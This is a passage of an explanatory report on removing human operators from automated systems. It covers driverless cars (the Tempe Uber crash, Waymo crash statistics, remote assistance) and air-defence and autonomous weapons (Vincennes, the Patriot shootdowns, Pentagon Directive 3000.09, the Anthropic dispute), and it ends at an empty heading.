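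But these conditions only make it possible to remove the operator. The Victoria line has had automatic driving, its own tunnels and trains that can stop safely since 1968, and it still has drivers. Places that removed the operator usually also had an occasion to change: a new building, a new line, worn-out trains, or a rocket company that wanted to land two boosters at once.

When the operator was removed, much of the work moved elsewhere. Passengers stuck in a lift press a button to speak to a call centre. Controllers on driverless metros watch the trains remotely, talk to passengers by intercom and send mobile staff to a stopped train. At the rocket ranges, the Air Force's chief engineer in Florida said that the new system "shifts the workload to the front-end of the launch process", where analysts write and test the mission rules. Herman, in *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites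 access to space*, adds that fewer people sit at the consoles on launch day. Those who do can still follow the flight on a display, but they are out of the control loop because the ground transmitters can no longer destroy the rocket.

A control room works well for lifts and metros because they can stay stopped until an operator responds. Driverless car companies also use remote assistance, but a car waiting for help may be stopped in traffic.

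## Driverless cars: removing the driver in stages

A driverless car that can't continue can stop, as a train can, but it may then block an ambulance or be hit by another car. It also shares the road with cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers, with no barriers like a station's platform doors to keep them apart. Even so, some cities already have driverless taxis, though nearly all the world's other cars still have a driver. In October 2015 a Google test car carried a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else aboard. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

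### Four ways to share the driving

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0, with none, to Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere a person can. No Level 5 car exists. The driver's job changes most between Levels 2 and 4, which IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes in plain terms. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body that American insurers fund.)

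| Arrangement | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted driving (Level 2) | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Watches the road throughout and corrects mistakes |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | Drives within its operating domain and may ask for a takeover | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| Test car with a safety driver | Tries to do all the driving | A trained employee watches and corrects mistakes |
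| Driverless car with remote assistance (Level 4) | Does all the driving within its operating domain | A distant employee answers its questions |

A safety driver testing a car intended to reach Level 4 has much the same task as the owner of a Level 2 car. Both are on the loop and have to notice the car's mistakes themselves. With conditional automation (Level 3), the car is supposed to detect its own limits and give the driver enough warning to take over.

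### Why several companies skipped the takeover stage

Google once planned to sell a system that would drive on motorways while the driver watched the road. It lent test cars to employees, who promised to stay attentive, and filmed them. In 2017 John Krafcik, chief executive of Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, said the cameras had recorded people putting on make-up, playing with their phones and, in one case, sleeping at about 90 kilometres per hour. The company gave up on handing control back to a driver. Ford announced a similar decision in 2017, after its engineers had nodded off in test cars.

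These employees failed at assisted driving, where they had been told to keep watching. Conditional automation lets the same kind of driver look away but still relies on them to respond within seconds of a takeover request. Under the international rule for such systems, the car generally waits ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop by itself. Some drivers in the takeover experiments needed longer than that to regain control. To cover for a driver who never responds, the car must be able to reach a safe state alone, which is already much of what a driverless car needs.

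The two kinds of business also gain different things from automation. A taxi company saves no wages while someone must sit ready at the wheel, but a private owner is in the car anyway and may pay to be able to read in a traffic jam. Mercedes began selling a conditional system in Germany in 2022, at first only for motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres per hour, a speed at which stopping in the lane is less dangerous. Cars with such systems remain very rare, according to IIHS.

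### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the safety driver.

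| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Looked down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or driving along the next lane | Looked down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Looked down |
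| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around it | Looked down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path, and an emergency; the software held back the brakes for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Still an emergency; an alarm sounded and the software planned to slow down gently | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer |

The car was travelling at 63 kilometres per hour when it hit her. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

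The sensors had detected Herzberg in time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also did not account for people crossing the road outside marked crossings, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

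Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path and slowed the car to less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance.

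Uber's software delayed braking for one second in an emergency because false alarms might otherwise have caused violent manoeuvres. If maximum programmed braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software would not use it just to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the safety driver to act instead, but the software did not alert the driver when the delay began. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, which is less time than even the forewarned pilots in the 1951 report took to react.

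The NTSB calculated that, even without the alarm, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. But the safety driver's phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, partly to run more cars. Supervisors had video of every driver but seldom looked at it. In under a year, their few checks, usually made after a tip-off, caught 18 drivers breaking the rule on phone use, which suggests the problem went beyond one careless employee.

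The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to keep watch as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The safety driver was first charged with negligent homicide, according to ABC15. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*.

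When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped suppressing braking. It also limited its cars to 40 kilometres per hour, which gave everyone more time to react.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Crashes like the one in Tempe are too rare for a short trial to show whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver. If deaths occur at a rate of R per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about exp(−R·n). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below R, a company has to drive so far without a death that this chance falls to 5 per cent:

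exp(−R·n) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/R

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had covered only 1.3 million miles at the time of the study.

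Each death raises the required mileage. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one death and 6.3 after two, so a fleet with two deaths would need about 580 million miles. Estimating a rate of this size to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release.

Injuries are a more practical measure because they are far more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives only about 4 million miles without an injury. A company still has to put its cars on the road to learn whether they injure people more often than human drivers do, but it can learn this fairly soon.

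### What the crash records show now

Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes its rates and the number of crashes it estimates it avoided, and the following totals can be worked out from these:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
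| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

The first row has only three crashes, so chance matters a good deal. But even if Waymo's true rate would normally produce nine such crashes over this distance, the reduction would still be about 85 per cent.

The middle column depends on how Waymo builds its human benchmark. Waymo starts with police records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out motorways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crowded areas have more crashes. The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own vehicle, so comparing its rate with one crash per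 200 miles would make its cars look twice as dangerous as they are.

Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises their injury-crash figure on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. The 32 per cent is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

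IIHS made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and counted the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. Its rate was only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

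For injuries, however, IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The smaller advantage in police-reportable crashes may be partly due to Waymo's expensive sensors, since a light knock can do enough damage to make a crash reportable. IIHS had to take the mileage from Waymo but chose the crashes itself, so its study is the best independent support for the company's claim.

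Empty cars complicate the injury figures, because nobody inside them can be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort all companies' federal crash reports. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers. Among the more severe crashes, 28 per cent of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of those with human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers the figure was 44 per cent, so empty seats explained about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set them off fell as much as injury crashes did. Empty seats therefore can't account for most of the reduction in injury crashes.

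Waymo's advantage also varies with the type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear collisions, about half the 169 that human drivers would have had. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit someone else. Jang saw no sign in the data that the cars were inviting these collisions by braking abruptly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 recent crashes that caused an injury or opened an airbag. In one, an SUV trying to drive around a Waymo on a motorway hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 4.5 metres onto the road below. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and it would leave out a similar crash on a city street if nothing touched the Waymo. Police records also leave out vehicles that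 nothing touched, so the comparison treats both sides equally, but it can't detect whether driverless cars cause more crashes of this kind.

Critics also question whether the average driver is the right standard, since the average includes drunk and exhausted people and old cars. The age of the cars makes little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insurance pricing, summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data for a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

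A comparison with professional drivers would matter most to a city considering replacing its taxis. Miller (2026) quotes a New York report which found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire fleet but a much higher rate of serious ones. Miller rejects the second finding. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that differences between two databases' definitions of "serious" could change the result severalfold, so the claim isn't reliable until the definitions match.

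Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is more sceptical of the whole record and adds that cities have better ways to prevent deaths. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that robotaxis' strange mistakes mean little until someone counts them and compares them with the human mistakes the cars avoid. The Argument is right about Waymo's record on injuries, but Zipper's title still holds for deaths. Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance given by Kalra and Paddock's formula, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies, and at least two people have died in crashes in which another vehicle ran into a driverless Waymo. The company says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes.

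IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because its competitors did not publish their driverless mileage. Another limit is that the cars stay on roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also pools years of driving with different versions of its software, so a fault in the newest version could take a long time to show up in the total.

All these comparisons are between driverless cars and people driving without the automation. The break-even condition depends on whether a safety driver in a Waymo would prevent more crashes than they caused, and the published rates don't show that.

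### How remote assistance works

A driverless car still needs help with situations it doesn't understand. In Waymo's system the help takes the form of information, and the car keeps control of the steering and brakes:

1. The car meets something unclear, such as a lane that cones seem to close. It slows down or stops if necessary and sends a request with live video.
2. An employee looks at the video and the car's own picture of its surroundings.
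3. The employee answers a question, for instance whether the road is closed, or suggests a path around the obstacle.
4. The car checks the advice against its sensors and drives on by itself. It can reject a suggestion that looks unsafe.
5. If this doesn't work, the car stays where it is or pulls over, and the company sends someone to drive or tow it away.

This arrangement avoids the problem of steering over a delayed link, because a late answer delays the car but does not make it swerve. It also means the remote employee can't prevent a collision, so if a child runs into the road, the car has to brake on its own.

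Published staffing figures differ widely. A 2023 Chinese guideline requires at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, said in late 2023 that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and answered more than 98 per cent of requests within three seconds. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The jobs differ, since a Chinese safety officer may have to take control, whereas a Waymo assistant gives advice.

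Cruise also said its cars were receiving help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, one assistant could serve 33 cars if the requests came one after another. But requests overlap, so a company that wants to answer them within seconds needs spare staff.

### When stopping goes wrong

Regulators call a driverless car's safe state a minimal-risk condition. Arizona's rules define it as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, that the car reaches after a failure. Two incidents in San Francisco show that what counts as reasonably safe depends heavily on the car's surroundings.

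On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to clear the lane. The car then pulled towards the kerb, dragging the woman, who was trapped underneath, for about six metres. She survived with severe injuries. A person at the wheel would probably have got out to look, but a remote assistant could hardly have understood the scene in the few seconds before the car moved again.

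California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise changed the software in 950 cars, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that the public reaction to a crash by an immature system could halt the whole industry. The reaction to Cruise's crash helped to end that company, but Waymo kept growing.

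On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes they first sent a request to a human assistant for confirmation. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting in junctions held up traffic. Waymo suspended the service that evening. It later gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with fewer requests.

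Sharing assistants among many cars works only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose 500 cars request help at the same moment, 70 assistants are free, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The last car waits about three and a half minutes, and by then the first cars may need help again at another dark signal. Redundant flight computers have the same weakness when every copy contains the same mistake. Hiring more assistants helps less than enabling the cars to handle the common cause themselves.

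People also have to collect stranded cars. In Jang's data, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes and only the other vehicle in 159, even though the automated car was usually standing still when someone hit it. Companies tow a car whenever it can't resume driving by itself, including after a minor collision that wouldn't stop a human driver from going home.

### Deciding that the car can go out alone

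Waymo removes the human driver in stages. First, a specialist sits behind the wheel while the car drives itself. Then the car carries only employees, with nobody behind the wheel, and finally it carries the public. In July 2026, Waymo said it would soon begin employee rides in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and that a new vehicle model was driving with specialists aboard. Waymo thus repeats some of the stages when it enters a new city or introduces a new vehicle model.

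Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and gave its first rides without one in January 2026, in a few cars. In China, Baidu said its Apollo Go service was giving more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025. Its competitors Pony.ai and WeRide also run taxis with nobody at the wheel. Beijing issued permits in steps, first allowing the safety officer to move out of the driver's seat and later to leave the car.

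Waymo's stated criterion for release is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The company sets limits for different kinds of hazard, tests each new version of the software against those limits and writes up the evidence in a document called a safety case. Waymo itself decides whether the evidence is good enough.

Governments differ widely in how closely they check a company's decision to remove the driver. Under Arizona's 2018 order, a company testing cars without anyone inside had to state in writing that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a minimal-risk condition, and were registered and insured. The NTSB found that the state had no process for verifying the statement. A company testing with a safety driver, as Uber was, did not have to file one. The NTSB recommended that experts review an application, including a plan for inattentive safety drivers, before any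 test begins. California requires a permit, a communication link to the car and a plan for dealing with the police. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 calls for driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark, and nobody has yet measured the crash rate of such careful and competent drivers.

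## Air defence and autonomous weapons: approving or stopping an attack

A driverless car that needs help can usually stop and wait for it, but a warship with a missile coming towards it has no safe option. Holding fire may get the crew killed, and firing may kill people who were no threat. Since about 1980, navies and armies have had weapons that can fire without an order, yet they usually keep someone in a position to approve or stop the shot. How much that person can contribute depends mainly on how much time they have.

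### How long a ship has

Radar waves travel in almost straight lines, so a missile that flies just above the sea stays hidden behind the horizon until it is close. From a height h, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away, where R is the radius of the Earth. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. With both heights in metres, this gives

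detection distance ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres

A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 92 seconds later. At 900 metres per second, it takes 31 seconds.

The crew can't use all of this time, because their interceptor missile needs some of it to reach the attacker. Suppose the interceptor averages 800 metres per second and the crew want to hit the attacker 10 kilometres from the ship, far enough away to allow a second shot.

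| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection until the missile is 10 km away | 59 s | 20 s |
| Flight time of the interceptor | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Time left to notice, identify, decide and fire | 46 s | 7 s |

A practised team can check a transponder code and try a radio call in 46 seconds. Someone with only seven seconds may manage to press a button, but will hardly learn anything the computer does not already have.

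Commanders can gain time by raising the radar. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres can in principle detect the same missile from 400 kilometres away, which gives the ship 22 minutes against the slower missile and about seven against the faster one.

### Weapons with a choice of modes

Designers of air-defence weapons let the crew choose how much to automate. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship over roughly the last 1.5 kilometres of a missile's approach. Even a slower anti-ship missile covers that distance in about five seconds. The gun can search, track and fire by itself in automatic mode, while in manual mode a sailor must give the order to fire.

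The Navy's Aegis, which defends ships, and the Army's land-based Patriot guide missiles over much longer distances. Kahn and colleagues find the two systems' modes nearly identical.

| Aegis | Patriot | What the crew does | Operator's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Labels each radar contact as friendly, unknown or hostile | In the loop |
| Automatic identification rules | Automatic identification | Works with labels that the computer has assigned | In the loop for firing |
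| Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement | Fires at targets the computer has picked out | In the loop (consent) |
| Auto-Special | Automatic engagement | Can halt an attack the computer has begun | On the loop (veto) |

In the last mode, the system fires at anything that meets conditions set in advance. A commander still makes the decision, but earlier and for a whole class of targets. On a ship, the captain chooses the mode. Patriot crews follow theatre-wide orders on when they may fire.

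Ships have been hit both when a Phalanx anti-missile gun was on standby and when one was in automatic mode. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles while its Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died. In February 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode when the battleship Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to decoy an Iraqi missile. The gun fired at the strips, and some rounds hit the Missouri.

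### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain believed an Iranian fighter was descending towards his ship, and he had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and firing.

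According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis showed that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The Navy's investigators thought a sailor had probably picked up a military transponder code from another aircraft at the airfield. The screens showed altitude only as a number, so someone had to compare successive readings during a gun battle to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

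The investigators called the crew's error "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and fitted the data to it. They had reason to expect one, because intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend and the Stark had been hit a year before. The crew had minutes to decide, whereas a ship facing a sea-skimming missile has seconds, but they still shot down the airliner.

Aegis might still have fired on the flight in its automatic mode. That would have depended on the firing conditions its officers had set, and officers who expected an attack might have set them broadly.

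### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made the opposite mistake. On 23 March 2003 a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew thought they were the target and fired, killing both airmen. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. British investigators concluded that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it turned. On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. The pilot of an American F-16 also attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one, but nobody died.

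Kahn and colleagues report that in some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on the misidentified aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and described a chain of human and machine failures. It found that the system's operating philosophy, displays and software were badly suited to the mission.

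The crews also made a statistical mistake in trusting the classification. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the invasion, while Iraq fired very few ballistic missiles, so even a low error rate could make many of the alarms false. Suppose 10,000 friendly flights and ten enemy missiles pass through a battery's view, and the computer recognises every missile but mislabels one aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. It will then report 20 missiles, half of which are friendly aircraft.

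A crew can correct such errors only if it has evidence that the computer lacks, such as a list of planned flights or a working link to other radars. In the break-even condition, r was very low for the Patriot crews because they failed to catch the machine's mistakes, and the Vincennes crew added to m by making a mistake of its own.

### Two services, two sets of habits

The Army and Navy trained crews differently on these similar systems. In its 2002 guidance, the Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and warned that crews would have very little time against ballistic missiles. Critics said the training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. Their confidence also came from the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army credited Patriot with many successes that outside analysts later disputed.

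The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a contact, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty, and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short, the manual told sailors to assume the contact was an enemy.

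That last instruction largely determines what happens in a fast attack, because when time is short, a lack of evidence counts as permission to fire. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned. One wrongly destroyed airliner and two wrongly destroyed jets are too few cases to rank the two services, especially since Patriot batteries were operating among many friendly aircraft. The cases do show that the choice of mode doesn't settle whether the crew or the system decides, because a crew that confirms every proposal makes a consent system automatic in practice.

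### What US policy requires

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets the US military's rules on autonomous weapons. Its original purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting targets rather than by how advanced the technology is.

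| Category | Who selects the target | Operator's place |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator selects a target or a specific group of targets | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised | The weapon, while an operator watches and can halt it | On the loop |
| Autonomous | The weapon, once someone has activated it | Out of the loop |

The Pentagon classes a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous, even though operators may be unable to recall it after launch. Being in the loop in the Pentagon's sense therefore means choosing the target, and does not guarantee that anyone can stop the attack.

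The directive does not prohibit any of the three categories. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 the US government explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, since the right level may differ between weapons and between functions of the same weapon. A commander can meet the standard by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

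The policy also requires testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to test its software again if learning changes it. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. Weapons that the policy covers also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive this if there is an urgent military need.

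The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the human-judgement standard in the Pentagon's directive does not mean a human is in the loop. Yet a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The official's statement fits the directive only if it means that a person always decides to deploy the weapon, which is also true of landmines.

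Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the policy does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and says there are no known reports that the United States has used one. The Pentagon has not said so directly. Some weapons could already change category if their users changed the rules. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, can recognise and track targets by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

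### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each with four AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked them to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its model Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them.

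On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court on 9 March. A district judge in California blocked the measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the appeals court's decision undid the first ruling.

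The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who may set limits on a use that may not exist yet. Nobody has publicly shown that the Pentagon runs Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations its software could support. Anthropic did not want to rely on existing policy, because that policy already allowed the use it was refusing to support.

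### Rewriting the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum also requires an annual review, the first fixed schedule the policy has had. In a letter to Hegseth objecting to the deadline, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and warned that hurried testing could lead to more friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into hitting an ally's civilians, causing the ally to close its bases to American forces.

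The deadline passed on 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days.

Congress was meanwhile working on rules of its own in the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June by 18 votes to 9. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main requirements:

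- operators can supervise a system and intervene or end its attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control;
- the system records the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- the Pentagon collects reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law, ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, and urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, which put the directive into law, would block the removal of people from attack decisions. That claim is too strong if it refers to the judgement standard, which has never required a person to approve each attack. The restrictions on designers would come from the provisions on supervision and intervention.

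The House passed its own bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published negotiated language, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had released versions that still differed. Neither was law at that point, so the human-judgement standard still rested on a directive that the Pentagon can change without a vote. The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also has sections on standards for autonomous weapons used against small drones and autonomy requirements for unmanned ships.

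The Pentagon is also building an organisation to use such weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and reach a first working capability by 1 October 2027. An internal memo sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for proposing a commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

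### When the enemy cuts the link

In Ukraine, radio jamming threatens the operator's role more than any legal change does. An operator who flies an attack drone by video needs a radio link, which the enemy can drown out with noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal at the drone is (10/0.5)² = 400 times as strong as the operator's. Better antennas and hills can change this ratio, but jammers usually stand near the things they protect, so the link tends to fail just before the attack.

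A drone that needs consent for its final dive is useless if it loses contact with its operator. Designers therefore let the operator pick a target on the screen and give the drone software to track and hit it without further contact. At 30 metres per second, a drone that loses contact 500 metres out flies for another 17 seconds. During that time, the operator can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

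Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 appears to have combined human selection with this kind of software. According to Just Security, operators chose the final groups of targets at airfields deep inside Russia, and the drones could adjust their path and pick out targets after losing the signal. Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, may go further. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. That account comes from Russia's enemy, and nobody can tell from a drone's hardware how its users set it up for a particular flight.

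Such claims are hard to settle. For example, a 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this and says a person is meant to carry out the attack.

Drones can withstand jamming without being autonomous. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries video and commands that radio jammers cannot block. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, but it keeps the operator in control until impact.

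Weapons have often been allowed to attack on their own soon after they became able to, at least when their targets are machines.

| Decision | A machine could first make it | The person left |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at a missile close to a ship | 1980, with Phalanx | 1980, but only while the crew has chosen automatic mode |
| Choosing an enemy radar to attack | Early 1990s, with Israel's Harpy drone | At launch, from the early 1990s |
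| Choosing ground targets by camera | By February 2025, reportedly, with the V2U | Reportedly the same year |

The Harpy attacks radars, which emit a signal, so it only has to recognise that signal and fly towards it. A weapon that finds its targets by camera has a harder task, because it has to distinguish a military lorry from a civilian one, and a soldier who is fighting from one who is surrendering.

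### Target lists that outpace their checkers

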